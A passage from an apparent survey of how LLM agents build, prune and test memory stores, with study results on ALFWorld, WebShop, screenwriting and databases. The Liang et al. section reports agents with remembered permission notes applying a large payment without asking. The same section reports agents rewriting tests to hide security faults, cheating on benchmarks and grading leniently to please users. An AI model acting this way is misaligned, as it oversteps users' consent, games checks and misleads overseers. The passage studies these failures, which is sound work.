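If the store is over its size limit, TrackRL also deletes entries that have been tested enough and have shown no benefit. It lets the store exceed the limit rather than delete an entry that is still being tested. This avoids the hasty deletions that the simple score causes.

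Zhu, Duan and colleagues follow three entries through training on ALFWorld. The system removed one as harmful when its utility reached −0.11. It retired another at training step 39, after mastery had risen from 0.5 to 0.97 while utility stayed at zero. It kept the third, which had a utility of 0.07 after 310 comparisons, so even a clearly useful entry added only about seven percentage points.

They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna writing the entries. In familiar rooms, the success rates were as follows.

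| Version | Tested with entries (%) | Tested without entries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TrackRL | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| TrackRL, never removes entries | 71.9 | 53.1 |
| GRPO | n/a | 58.6 |

The agent that kept every entry did worse with its memory turned off than an agent that had never had any entries. The memory-off test is meant to detect this dependence. A version that either gave the agent all the retrieved entries or withheld them all scored 61.7% with entries, so estimating each entry's effect separately also helped.

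The gains were smaller in other conditions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the writer, TrackRL scored 68.8% with entries and 65.6% without. When training started from a model already fine-tuned on worked solutions, GRPO reached 93.6% and TrackRL 96.1% without entries.

Most entries were deleted because the store was full, and few were retired or removed for harm. As evidence built up, most utilities settled near zero, and the extreme ones usually belonged to entries with few comparisons. A designer who keeps the entries with the highest early scores will therefore keep many that scored well by chance.

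### What happens when an agent stores everything

These comparisons need several attempts at the same task, but a deployed agent usually attempts a task once and then has to decide whether to store the result.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested that decision on three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini with fixed weights. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. The agents' memories hold whole past answers rather than distilled lessons. Each agent began with 100 or 180 examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,400 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

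| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Answers that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Answers that match the correct one | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, though the difference was clear for only two of the three agents. Strict selection was best for all three, but it assumes a perfect judge, which Xiong and colleagues simulated by comparing each answer with the known correct one.

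They attribute these results to *experience-following*, the agent's tendency to give an answer much like a stored one when the new task closely resembles the stored task. As the store grows, close matches become more common and the agent copies more. If the stored answer is wrong, the agent repeats the mistake and saves its new answer, which becomes another bad example for later tasks. They call this *error propagation*.

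To measure the effect of errors in the stored paths, one experiment reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. The agent fell further and further behind this corrected version when it stored everything, and also when it relied on a language model's approval to decide what to store. With strict selection, the agent began behind the corrected version, caught up, and passed it after about 2,000 tasks.

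Xiong and colleagues then tried two ways of deleting records. Deleting those the agent had seldom retrieved recently shrank the stores by 60% to 85% and lowered performance by at most 1.5 points. The other method deleted a record if the tasks it was retrieved for had gone badly on average. It closely resembles the smoothed score, and the table shows its results with each judge.

| Judge | Deletion by past results | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
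|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares with correct answer | No | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Compares with correct answer | Yes | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Language model | No | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Language model | Yes | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |

Even a crude score was enough to improve the store when the judge was reliable. Deletion with an unreliable judge made two of the three agents worse, because the judge's errors affected which records were added and which were deleted. Deletion also doesn't fix mistakes that the agent has already copied into newer records.

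Much of the benefit came from removing what Xiong and colleagues call *misaligned* records. These resembled new tasks, but the agent's answers to those tasks were quite different from the stored ones. Such records take up space in the prompt and give little guidance.

### Testing each edit before it goes in

Deleting an entry also discards whatever was right about it. *SkillCycle* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead revises skills and tests every revision. It aims to produce an agent that eventually works without skills, so the store serves only as training material.

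In the first phase, the skills stay fixed and the agent trains without them in its prompt. The weight updates use its episode results and an OPID-style comparison of its words with and without a skill.

In the second phase, the weights stay frozen while the skills change:

1. The system looks for actions that a skill made much more or less likely. To find the rule responsible, it deletes one rule at a time and recalculates the action's probability.
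2. It proposes to keep, rewrite, drop or add rules. A failure that no existing rule covers can prompt an addition.
3. It runs the frozen policy on the same tasks and random seeds, with and without each edit. A *gain* is a failure that becomes a success, and a *loss* is the reverse.
4. It accepts an edit if gains exceed losses overall and no affected type of task gets worse on balance.
5. It compares the whole revised store with the old one, and restores the old one if the revision doesn't pass.

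The probabilities show which rules influence the agent but not whether the influence is good. A bad rule, such as one that makes "clean tomato" more likely at the countertop, can also have a strong influence. Only the test runs can separate good rules from bad ones, and because the weights are frozen, a change in results can't come from further training.

Li, Shen and colleagues list all ten edits from one round on ALFWorld with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each edit had 48 pairs of runs, except the one about invalid actions, which had 240.

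| Edit | Gains | Losses | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add recovery from a failed simple search | 1 | 1 | No |
| Rewrite readiness to clean | 0 | 1 | No |
| Rewrite search on cooling tasks | 3 | 6 | No |
| Rewrite picking up visible objects to heat | 0 | 1 | No |
| Rewrite holding on to objects to heat | 0 | 4 | No |
| Rewrite the rule on invalid actions | 4 | 5 | No |
| Rewrite recovery from repeated looking | 7 | 5 | Yes |
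| Rewrite fetching the remaining object (two-object tasks) | 3 | 7 | No |
| Rewrite placing a held object (two-object tasks) | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| Rewrite search recovery (two-object tasks) | 3 | 6 | No |

The system accepted two of the ten edits. Together, the ten produced 28 gains and 39 losses, so adopting every plausible rewrite would probably have made the system's advice worse.

The evidence for the two accepted edits is weak. The better one changed ten outcomes, seven for the better and three for the worse. If it had no real effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of at least seven heads in ten tosses is

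$$\frac{120 + 45 + 10 + 1}{1024} \approx 0.17$$

and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is about 0.34. This is a two-sided *sign test*, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05. For the other accepted edit, with seven gains and five losses, the value is about 0.77.

By the same reasoning, the rule is lenient. If all ten edits had been useless and had changed as many outcomes as they did, but at random, about four would have shown more gains than losses. The check on individual task types would stop some of these. The gate is therefore better at blocking harmful edits than at identifying good ones. Li, Shen and colleagues describe their criteria as empirical, not as significance tests.

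### Does repeated revision improve the agent?

Li, Shen and colleagues tested whether revising skills helps the trained policy by comparing four ways of training from the same starting model. The first used GiGPO, reinforcement learning without skills. The second trained with a fixed set of skills, the third revised the skills once, and the fourth revised them after each cycle of training. The two revising versions had the same total budget for proposing and testing edits. The table gives the success rates, in percent, when the policies were tested without skills after the third cycle.

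| Training | ALFWorld, 1.7 billion parameters | WebShop, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 55.0 | 63.5 |
| Fixed skills | 48.6 | 63.3 |
| Skills revised once | 52.3 | 72.9 |
| Skills revised repeatedly | 53.6 | 74.7 |

On ALFWorld, plain reinforcement learning did best. Training with fixed skills lowered the score by 6.4 points, and repeatedly revising the skills recovered 5.0 of those points. GiGPO's agent also did best when all four agents could read skills during the test, scoring 61.3% compared with 58.3% for repeated revision. Most of these figures are uncertain by about five points either way, so the order of the top three is unclear, but the results give no reason to prefer skills on ALFWorld.

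The evidence for revision is stronger on WebShop, where revising the skills once raised the success rate by 9.6 points over fixed skills. Repeated revision added only another 1.8 points, or seven more successful purchases in 384 attempts. Both single and repeated revision beat plain reinforcement learning by a wide margin.

However, the WebShop scores come from 128 development tasks on the training side of the benchmark, and Li, Shen and colleagues state that they had not yet completed the official test. Their main claim, that their method outperforms OPID on WebShop, rests on a difference of 0.5 points (74.7% compared with 74.2%) between results from different sets of tasks.

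They also revised the skills without further training the agent, which shows the effect of better advice alone. On WebShop, the three-billion-parameter model succeeded in 221 of 384 attempts with the original skills, 262 after one revision and 261 after two. On ALFWorld, two revisions raised the smaller model's success rate from 49.4% to 52.5%. The first revision probably fixes the worst advice, which may leave little for the second to fix.

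### Keeping the test tasks separate

*SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar gate to a single document of advice for a model whose weights never change. It divides the tasks into training, selection and test sets. A second model reads attempts at the training tasks and proposes additions, deletions and replacements to the document. The system accepts the edited document only if it scores strictly higher on the selection tasks. It uses the test tasks only for the final score.

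The second model reads successes and failures in small batches, so it can look for repeated mistakes instead of reacting to one bad episode. A limit on the number of edits per step, which shrinks over time, keeps each version close to the last. The system also records rejected edits and how much each one lowered the score, and shows this record to the second model for the rest of that pass through the training tasks. This discourages the model from proposing the same edits again.

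The finished documents were 300 to 2,000 tokens long and came from only one to four accepted edits. This table gives GPT-5.5's scores on the test tasks, in percent.

| Advice in the prompt | ALFWorld | Spreadsheets | Office documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 41.8 | 33.1 |
| Written by a person | 91.8 | 72.9 | 66.9 |
| Written once by a model | 93.3 | 43.2 | 51.7 |
| SkillOpt | 95.5 | 80.7 | 72.1 |

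On ALFWorld, repeated testing improved on a model's first draft by about three games out of 134. On spreadsheets, the gain was more than 37 points. How much testing is worth doing depends on how good the first draft is.

Advice also needs testing on the model that will use it. The human-written ALFWorld advice that helped GPT-5.5 lowered the score of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini from 73.1% to 56.7%, while SkillOpt's advice raised it to 85.8%.

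Like SkillCycle's gate, this one can accept an edit that scored well by chance, especially since it tests every proposal on the same selection tasks. The separate test set doesn't prevent this, but it keeps those chance gains out of the reported score. SkillCycle's WebShop results lack that protection until someone runs the official test.

### Checking an entry against the environment

All these methods judge an entry by what happens when an agent uses it. A system can also check whether the entry is true. *Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) uses a separate *curator* agent for this. The curator maintains the memory after each task, and can read the environment but not change it.

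The curator proposes an entry, looks for evidence, and then saves, narrows or discards the entry. If a task agent has concluded that two database tables share a customer number, the curator can query other rows to see whether this is true. It can also check existing entries that may be out of date. The task agent can only read the memory, so it can't save its own mistakes there.

One test uses 40 questions about a database whose structure changes without notice after question 20. A curator without access to the database kept an entry with a field name that no longer existed. Another of its entries preserved a wrong calculation along with the answer. The table shows averages over five runs with GPT-5.4, with 95% confidence intervals.

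| Version | Questions passed (%) | Queries per question | Cost of the task agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 39 ± 4 | 8.8 | $3.38 |
| All earlier trajectories in the prompt | 61 ± 11 | 3.0 | $2.01 |
| Memory, curator reads only the trajectory | 70 ± 16 | 5.6 | $1.99 |
| Memory, curator checks the database | 73 ± 5 | 4.7 | $1.68 |

Most of the improvement came from having a memory at all. Checking the database added three points, well within the uncertainty, though results varied less between runs. The costs exclude the curator's work, so they don't show whether checking saves money overall.

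The same comparison on a database that didn't change gave similar results. Suresh and colleagues gave a wrong answer zero and a right answer between zero and one, with higher scores for using fewer queries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.35 points more per question with ordinary memory than without memory, and 0.42 more with checking. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gains were 0.25 and 0.26.

Checking works well for claims about the environment, such as a field name or a file's location. It is less useful for a strategy like "inspect files before editing", which can be sensible and still not help the agent. It also requires safe, read-only access to the environment. Without that, the curator has to rely on the trajectory alone.

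## How a memory built from narrow data misleads

A memory entry can accurately describe every episode it came from and still be a bad rule, because the episodes were too similar. The model that writes the lessons can only learn that a condition matters if the condition varies between episodes. In the tomato episode, the goal required a clean object, the game accepted the command "put", and a particular model chose the actions. Nothing in the record shows that the lesson might hold only under these conditions.

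The episodes behind a memory can be narrow in five common ways. These made-up examples show how each turns a true observation about the tomato task into a false rule.

| What the episodes share | True observation | False rule |
|---|---|---|
| A few tasks | In all three kitchens so far, the tomato was on a countertop. | Search only the countertops for food. |
| One version of the game | Every success ended with "put". | Finish with "put". (A newer version accepts only "move".) |
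| One outcome | Every successful attempt began with a look in the fridge. | Check the fridge first. |
| One model | The agent went to the sink, gave the clean command, and it worked. | Those two steps are enough. (This model always picks the object up first, so no lesson mentions it.) |
| One memory | Agents that had read "Keep trying" repeated the command, and some succeeded. | Repeating a failed command works. |

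The error can enter when a model writes the entry or when an agent reads it. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, separate the two with three sets of situations. For a history $H$ and an entry $m$ drawn from it, $\text{sc}(H)$ contains the situations in which the history justifies the behavior, $\text{sc}(m)$ those that the entry's wording covers, and $\text{sc}_\pi(m)$ those in which the agent $\pi$ acts on the entry. A mistake happens in a situation $x$ that is in $\text{sc}_\pi(m)$ but not in $\text{sc}(H)$. If $x$ is in $\text{sc}(m)$, the wording was too broad; otherwise, the wording correctly excluded $x$ and the agent applied the entry anyway.

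If a behavior is right only in its original context $c_0$ and the memory entry omits that context, even an agent that follows the entry exactly goes wrong with probability $P(x \neq c_0)$, where $x$ is the current context. For example, if ALFWorld's six task types were equally common, an agent that always went to the sink first would make a useless trip on five tasks out of six.

### Few tasks

The clearest case of an agent's memory that memorized its data comes from screenwriting. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) took professional scripts for short online dramas and reduced each episode to a plot outline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the episode from the outline, another model compared the result with the original, and Sonnet edited a library of rule cards to correct the differences. Sonnet's weights never changed.

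In early runs, the cards had no length limit. The longest reached 2,500 lines and read more like a log of incidents from each story than a set of rules.

Li and colleagues responded with a program that checks each edit before the system saves it. The program limits a card's advice to 1,200 tokens and the description of when to use it to 200. It also rejects cards longer than 50 lines, cards that mention episode numbers, and cards that recount what the model got wrong and what the human wrote instead. The length limits are meant to force the writer to leave out the details of a case and state the general rule. This seems sensible, but they report no comparison of libraries trained with and without the limits.

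They varied the number of training stories and tested each library on six unseen ones. The share of episodes that stop in mid-action, a common ending in the genre, was 34% with no library, 56% with cards from five stories, 45% with ten and 67% with twenty, compared with 62% for professionals. The ten-story library recommended voice-overs whenever dialogue hid a character's feelings, and voice-overs rose from 0.40 per episode to 1.09. With twenty stories, the rule allowed only a few uses, and the number fell to 0.52. Wider sampling helped in the end, but the ten-story results show that more data does not always give a better rule.

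When a memory store covers few tasks, the closest entry is often only a partial match. In *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such partial matches, using memories that were correct when stored. The tasks were questions about edited facts, logic problems with counterfactual premises, and cause-and-effect problems. In *matching* questions, the stored answer still applied. *Diverging* questions shared much of the stored text, but either a detail that decided the answer had changed or the question asked for something else.

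The experiments covered two models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Luna, each with four memory systems. In all 24 combinations of model, system and question set, memory raised accuracy on matching questions and lowered it on diverging ones. With Qwen and the Mem0 system, memory raised accuracy on the cause-and-effect problems from 60.1% to 79.6% when the questions matched and lowered it from 61.2% to 46.6% when they diverged. On those diverging questions, memory turned 16.9% of all answers from right to wrong and 2.3% from wrong to right.

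Tang and colleagues then split each memory into separate facts and varied how many of them the new question repeated. The memory had little effect when overlap was low, did the most harm when overlap was intermediate, and became useful as the question approached the stored one. The goal "Put a cool tomato in diningtable" has intermediate overlap with a memory about a clean tomato. The two goals share the object and the table and differ in one word, which is also why similarity search ranks the wrong entry first.

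Since they chose the diverging questions for this test, the results don't show how often an ordinary user would ask one.

### One environment or tool version

A correct observation becomes outdated most simply when a tool's version changes. The outdated ALFWorld commands that misled an agent in an earlier experiment had been correct when the system recorded them. Newer evidence concerns changes in the setting and the stakes, which are much harder for a program to correct for than a changed command name.

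In one example from Liang and colleagues, a user asks a coding agent to delete some benchmark results. The agent asks for confirmation, and the user replies that there is no need to check. Sonnet 4.6 then saves a note that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a later session, the user asks the agent to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified outside account. The agent applied it without checking in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without it.

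The user did waive confirmation, but only for one deletion. The writer left out that limit, just as a careless writer leaves "the goal asks for a clean object" out of the sink entry.

The full experiment used 20 such chores and six ways of telling the agent not to ask. The agent then started a new session with either its own note or the transcript of the earlier session. In the new session it received simulated high-stakes requests, and if it looked around, it would find a reason to ask the user before acting. A model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at 9. The prompt for the later tasks included instructions to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

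In a second experiment, the agent spent ten sessions updating outdated software tests for correct programs that it could not edit. It then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the locked program was faulty, often in a way that weakened security. The right response was now to leave the test failing and report the problem.

The table shows the percentage of everyday requests (such as canceling a care visit) that each Claude model acted on without checking, and the percentage of faulty programs in which the final test no longer detected the fault.

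| Model | Unsafe action: no memory | With transcript | With note | Fault hidden: no memory | With transcripts | With note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 34 | 79 | 11 | 45 | 78 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1 | 23 | 58 | 12 | 9 | 77 |
| Sonnet 5 | 11 | 14 | 39 | 3 | 1 | 82 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1 | 17 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 41 |
| Fable 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The notes caused harm well beyond the coding chores they came from. In 79% of the tests that agents weakened, across the five models, they kept the same check and changed the expected result to the faulty one, a repair that had previously been correct. In one case, a broken permission check gave unknown users administrator rights. Agents with notes hid this fault in 33 of 60 runs, and agents without memory hid it in none of 15.

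Liang and colleagues also used a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The notes on test repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%.

Memory also distorted grading, as users' preferences for comfort or rigor affected what the models judged correct. After conversations in which users had asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem in 55% of pairs, up from 21%, and missed 29.3% of wrong math solutions, up from 22.0%. Notes from users who had suffered from lax feedback made grading harsher. Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%, and all five Claude models gave strong olympiad proofs lower grades.

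A model judge rated 93% of the permission notes as broader than the instructions behind them. The transcripts, which included the full original setting, still increased unsafe actions, most of all for Sonnet 4.6, so agents also apply a memory too broadly when they read it. For Opus 4.8, the transcripts were as harmful as the notes on the everyday tasks. Transcripts were much safer on the software tests, where only Sonnet 4.6 hid more faults after reading them.

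Liang and colleagues scripted the early sessions and designed the later tasks to expose the problem, so these figures don't estimate how often deployed agents go wrong. The test-repair results also rest on only six notes for each combination of model and session count. Opus 4.8 hid 41% of the faults after ten sessions and 18% after fifteen, which suggests that the results depend heavily on how a single note happened to turn out.

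### One kind of outcome

Successes alone can't show which steps mattered, and in the screenwriting study, rules drawn only from them didn't improve Sonnet's episode endings. Sonnet wrote these rules directly from the professional scripts, without first attempting the episodes itself. It produced 131 cards with more than 114,000 tokens in total, yet only 32% of its episodes ended in mid-action, slightly fewer than with no library. When Sonnet learned from its own attempts and corrections, with the same stories, number of updates and length limit, it produced just 23 cards and 67% of its episodes ended in mid-action.

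Li and colleagues explain that a finished script doesn't show which mistakes the agent itself makes. Rules drawn from finished scripts raised voice-overs to 2.56 per episode, compared with 0.35 without a library and 0.22 in the human originals. A rule about how to use a voice-over may leave out how rarely professionals use them.

A memory built only from failures is also narrow. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, each on a series of tasks it had already failed three times. The memory started empty and received lessons only from further failures. Neither the agent nor the model writing the lessons was told whether an attempt had failed. The tests covered four environments, including ALFWorld and WebShop, and three ways of storing lessons: ReasoningBank, SkillOpt, and Evo-Harness, which builds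 general strategies and procedures for recurring tasks.

After each memory update, the agent retried the task that had prompted it. At intervals, it also attempted a fixed set of unseen tasks with its memory frozen. Its performance often improved somewhat on the retries, but these gains seldom carried over to the unseen tasks.

On WebArena's websites, between 3.5% and 15.4% of retries succeeded, but most agents scored no higher on unseen tasks at the end than at the start. On WebShop, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score with Evo-Harness fell from 31.1 to 23.8 out of 100. Some agents improved, such as Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, which rose from 21.6 to 32.2. Extending the series to 800 failed ALFWorld games didn't produce lasting gains either. Some individual results are very noisy, since WebArena's forum site has only 27 unseen tasks.

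Three annotators read the stored lessons alongside the attempts and found four kinds of fault. The table gives the percentage of Evo-Harness updates on ALFWorld that had each fault, and one update could have several.

| Fault | What happens | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | The lesson credits a step that contributed to the failure. | 29.9 | 21.2 |
| Misattribution | The lesson blames the wrong cause. | 38.6 | 31.0 |
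| Distortion | The lesson drops a condition or overstates its certainty. | 31.5 | 25.7 |
| Harmful guidance | An unsupported judgment becomes an order that causes new failures. | 36.2 | 23.9 |

One ALFWorld case closely resembles the habit of looking in the fridge first. The agent had to examine a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers in order, then found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and kept looking for the lamp until its 30 steps ran out. The resulting entry contains praise for this search and advice to finish one type of container before starting another. The agent did find the statue this way, but searching the drawers took two thirds of its steps.

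In one WebShop case, a stored rule distorted how the site works. Shoppers on a results page must click "Back to Search" before they can type a new search. The stored rule told the agent to click the button every time it reached a results page, which would prevent the agent from ever opening a product.

Removing incorrect lessons didn't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues removed every entry that failed a manual check and repeated the test in five settings. The remaining entries helped modestly on the tasks they came from. On unseen tasks, the final score was still no better than without memory in four of the five settings, because the lessons remained tied to particular steps of the original tasks. For example, "Tomatoes are on countertop 2" would pass the manual check if it were true in the original task, but it may be false in another.

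With Qwen3.5-27B, learning from the agent's own successes raised scores on unseen tasks more than learning from failures did. This remained true when Zhao and colleagues showed the agent the official explanation of each failure, or let it explore the failed task for ten more turns. Learning from a random mixture of tasks, with both successes and failures, usually gave scores in between. However, the successes came from tasks that the model had solved three times out of three, so the difference may arise because easier tasks produce clearer lessons.

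This does not conflict with the screenwriting result, because the successful agents recorded commands they could carry out again, whereas a finished script contains no record of how to write it.

### One model's habits

A model can only write corrections for mistakes that it makes. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, each build a library from the same five stories, then tested Opus with both. Opus did better with Sonnet's library than with its own on five of the six measures that had a preferred direction. For example, the share of episodes in which characters used key props rose by 15 points with Sonnet's library and by 3 points, which could be chance, with Opus's own.

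They suggest that Opus made few basic errors, so its cards rarely covered the basics. For example, in a kitchen task, a model that always picks up the object before going to the sink may write a lesson that omits that step. A different model that reads the lesson may then go to the sink without the object.

Borrowing another model's library did not always help. Kimi K2.6 did about equally well with either library, and the coding agents described earlier did better with their own memories.

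### Episodes shaped by the memory

A designer can delete the "Keep trying" entry, but the trajectories of agents that followed it remain. In some of them, an agent repeats the clean command several times and eventually succeeds. A model that later reads those trajectories may write "Cleaning often takes several attempts", which repeats the error in different words. *More Memory, Worse Agents* calls this *error reproduction*. It differs from experience-following, in which an agent copies a stored answer directly, because the original entry is no longer in the store.

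The direct evidence is suggestive at best. The paper introducing that system flagged a stored entry if episodes that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than episodes that didn't. It then traced each newer entry to its ancestors, the entries that were in the prompt when the agent produced the trajectories behind it. In most of the six settings, newer entries with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged too. The largest gap was 55 points, for Llama 4 Scout on ALFWorld.

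Task difficulty could produce the same pattern, since a good entry and its descendants may all be flagged just because they come up on hard tasks. The designers also didn't run the experiment that would settle the question, which is to delete an entry and check whether its error returns.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* provides better evidence that storing conclusions does harm. It compared two versions of an agent that both wrote fresh guidance for each task. One discarded the guidance afterwards, and the other kept it for later tasks. Success rates were measured on unseen tasks and averaged over three runs.

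| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded (%) | Guidance stored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0 | 47.3 |

The weaker model lost much more from storing its guidance. The comparison can't distinguish the harm caused by rereading bad guidance from the harm caused by new guidance that repeats its errors.

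Filtering out bad entries did not reliably help. A memory that deleted the lowest-scoring fifth of its eligible entries every second round beat an ordinary store of distilled entries in one of six settings and did worse in four, though it also retrieved and wrote entries differently. In a separate WebShop test, GPT-5.5 screened each new entry before the system saved it, which raised the success rate of a store of distilled entries from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened entries to the agent that normally discards its guidance lowered that agent's success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

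### Remedies and the failures they address

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Collect episodes from more tasks, settings and models | Rules that fit a few cases | Tested in screenwriting, with uneven gains |
| State when the entry applies | Lessons that lose their setting | Tested indirectly, with mixed results |
| Limit an entry's length | Cards full of case detail | In use, but not compared with having no limit |
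| Keep counterexamples with the entry | Credit for steps that didn't matter | Not tested directly |
| Let the agent ignore the memory | Partly matching tasks | Tested on question answering, where it worked well |

An agent may not respect a condition stated in its memory. When Liang and colleagues rated the breadth of their permission notes, even the narrower ones led to unsafe actions in 79% of episodes, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote standing rules in 15% of its notes, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, but its notes still increased unsafe actions.

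More encouragingly, adding a long description of the user's hobbies to the memory file led Sonnet 4.6 to write fewer standing rules, and its rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%. Conditions are still worth writing, but a designer should both read an entry and test what the agent does with it.

Limiting the length of each card doesn't limit the number of cards, as the library of 131 shows. Shortening memories when the agent reads them can also hurt performance. On the diverging cause-and-effect questions, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 45.5% with Mem0's memories and 42.6% after a program compressed them. The compression may have removed the details that showed the mismatch.

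**Counterexamples.** A useful counterexample for the sink entry would be an episode in which the agent washed a mug that it only had to move, and ran out of steps. *More Memory, Worse Agents* comes closest to testing whether counterexamples help. One of its modes writes warnings from up to five failed trajectories, with one success for contrast. Using that mode on every task did worse than choosing among modes based on past results. But none of these studies attached a failed case to an entry and measured whether agents then applied the entry more carefully.

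Tang and colleagues compared several ways of weakening a memory's influence. The simplest was an instruction to give the current question priority when it conflicts with the memory. Their own method, MemTrim, splits each memory into facts and removes those that the question already states or contradicts. If a fact that supported the stored answer has changed, MemTrim also removes the answer. In the cool tomato example, it would discard the old plan to visit the sink, because that plan depended on the word "clean". These are GPT-5.6 Luna's scores on the cause-and-effect questions.

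| Treatment of the memory | Matching questions (%) | Diverging questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.8 | 58.4 |
| Mem0, unchanged | 80.4 | 45.5 |
| Instruction to put the question first | 81.6 | 58.8 |
| MemTrim | 84.5 | 64.9 |

The instruction removed the harm and kept the benefit with almost no downside, so it is a good first thing for a designer to try. Dropping memories below a similarity threshold helped much less, reaching 49.9% on the diverging questions, because misleading memories are usually similar enough to pass the threshold.

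An agent that acts over many steps may be harder to protect. The household agent could reject retrieved memories but rarely rejected those that no longer applied, and the prompt that told Claude models to be careful with irreversible actions didn't stop them from following their notes. Liang and colleagues propose a check outside the model that would ask the user before the agent took an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. They haven't tested it, but it doesn't depend on the agent noticing that a memory no longer applies.

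## Testing whether the gains carry over to new tasks

An agent whose memory holds the rule "Search only the countertops for food" will do well in any kitchen that keeps food on the countertops. To find the flaw in such a rule, a tester needs tasks that differ from the ones used to build the memory. The tester also needs comparison runs to check whether the memory caused the improvement.

### Three separate sets of tasks

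The designer first divides the tasks into three sets, as SkillOpt does. The memory comes from attempts at the *building* tasks. The designer uses the *selection* tasks to accept or reject edits and to choose settings such as the number of entries to retrieve, then runs the *final* tasks once to get the published score.

Without the third set, luck inflates the score. Suppose a designer tries ten equally good memories on 128 tasks, and the agent's true success rate with each is 70%. The best of the ten will typically score about 76%. Luck may have inflated SkillRL's ALFWorld result in this way, since its teacher wrote skills after reading validation failures.

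*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. A model edits an agent's memory after failed training tasks but never sees a fixed set of 86 other tasks. After all the editing was done, the researchers scored every version of the memory on those 86 tasks. Each edited version scored higher than the starting one, but the margins were too small for the acceptance check inside the editing loop to detect.

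Nearly identical tasks, such as cleaning a tomato and cleaning an apple in the same kitchen, have to stay in the same set. Otherwise memory entries about that kitchen's layout will inflate the final score.

### Four kinds of new task

Suppose the memory came from ALFWorld's placing and cleaning tasks.

| Final tasks | Example | Likely culprit if the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| New instances | Clean a fork in an unfamiliar kitchen | Entries about particular rooms |
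| New task family | Heat a potato | Entries that fit only cleaning |
| New environment | Run an experiment in ScienceWorld | Entries that depend on ALFWorld's rules |
| Changed tool | Clean a fork after the game renames "put" to "move" | Entries that repeat old commands |

An agent without memory also has to attempt all of these tasks, because a new family may be harder. What matters is the gap between the two agents' scores. In a new environment, a gap of zero can be a good result, because it means the advice did no harm where it didn't apply.

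Testing only on new instances of the same tasks probably gives the highest estimate of how well the gains carry over. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the tasks within each dataset were to one another. The agent's gain from memory rose with that similarity, with a correlation of 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures are rough because they are based on only about ten datasets.

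*MemTransfer* (2026) describes a finer version of the test for an agent in a simulated warehouse. The researchers build a memory from a demonstration that begins at one position, then start the agent somewhere else. In another condition, they replace two of each task's four demonstrations with histories from other tasks. As they point out, this both removes useful experience and adds irrelevant experience, so either change could cause a lower score. Adding the irrelevant histories while keeping all four demonstrations would separate the two effects.

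### Comparison runs

| Run | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| No memory | The agent could already do the tasks. |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | Any extra text in the prompt would have changed the score. |
| Raw trajectories from the building tasks | Plain examples work as well as distilled lessons. |
| No memory, with the same computing budget spent on extra attempts | The gain came from spending more. |

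An agent that trained with its memory also needs the memory-off test.

Including irrelevant text as a control can matter a great deal when testing whether memory helps. Jia and Li (2026), in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, had GPT-4o-mini drive a simulated car. They built each memory from eight practice episodes, froze it, and tested the driver on 100 episodes of merging into traffic. The driver avoided a collision in 51% of episodes without memory, 67% with similar past situations in its prompt, 66% with a more elaborate memory that stored situations as graphs, and 80% with meaningless padding of matching length.

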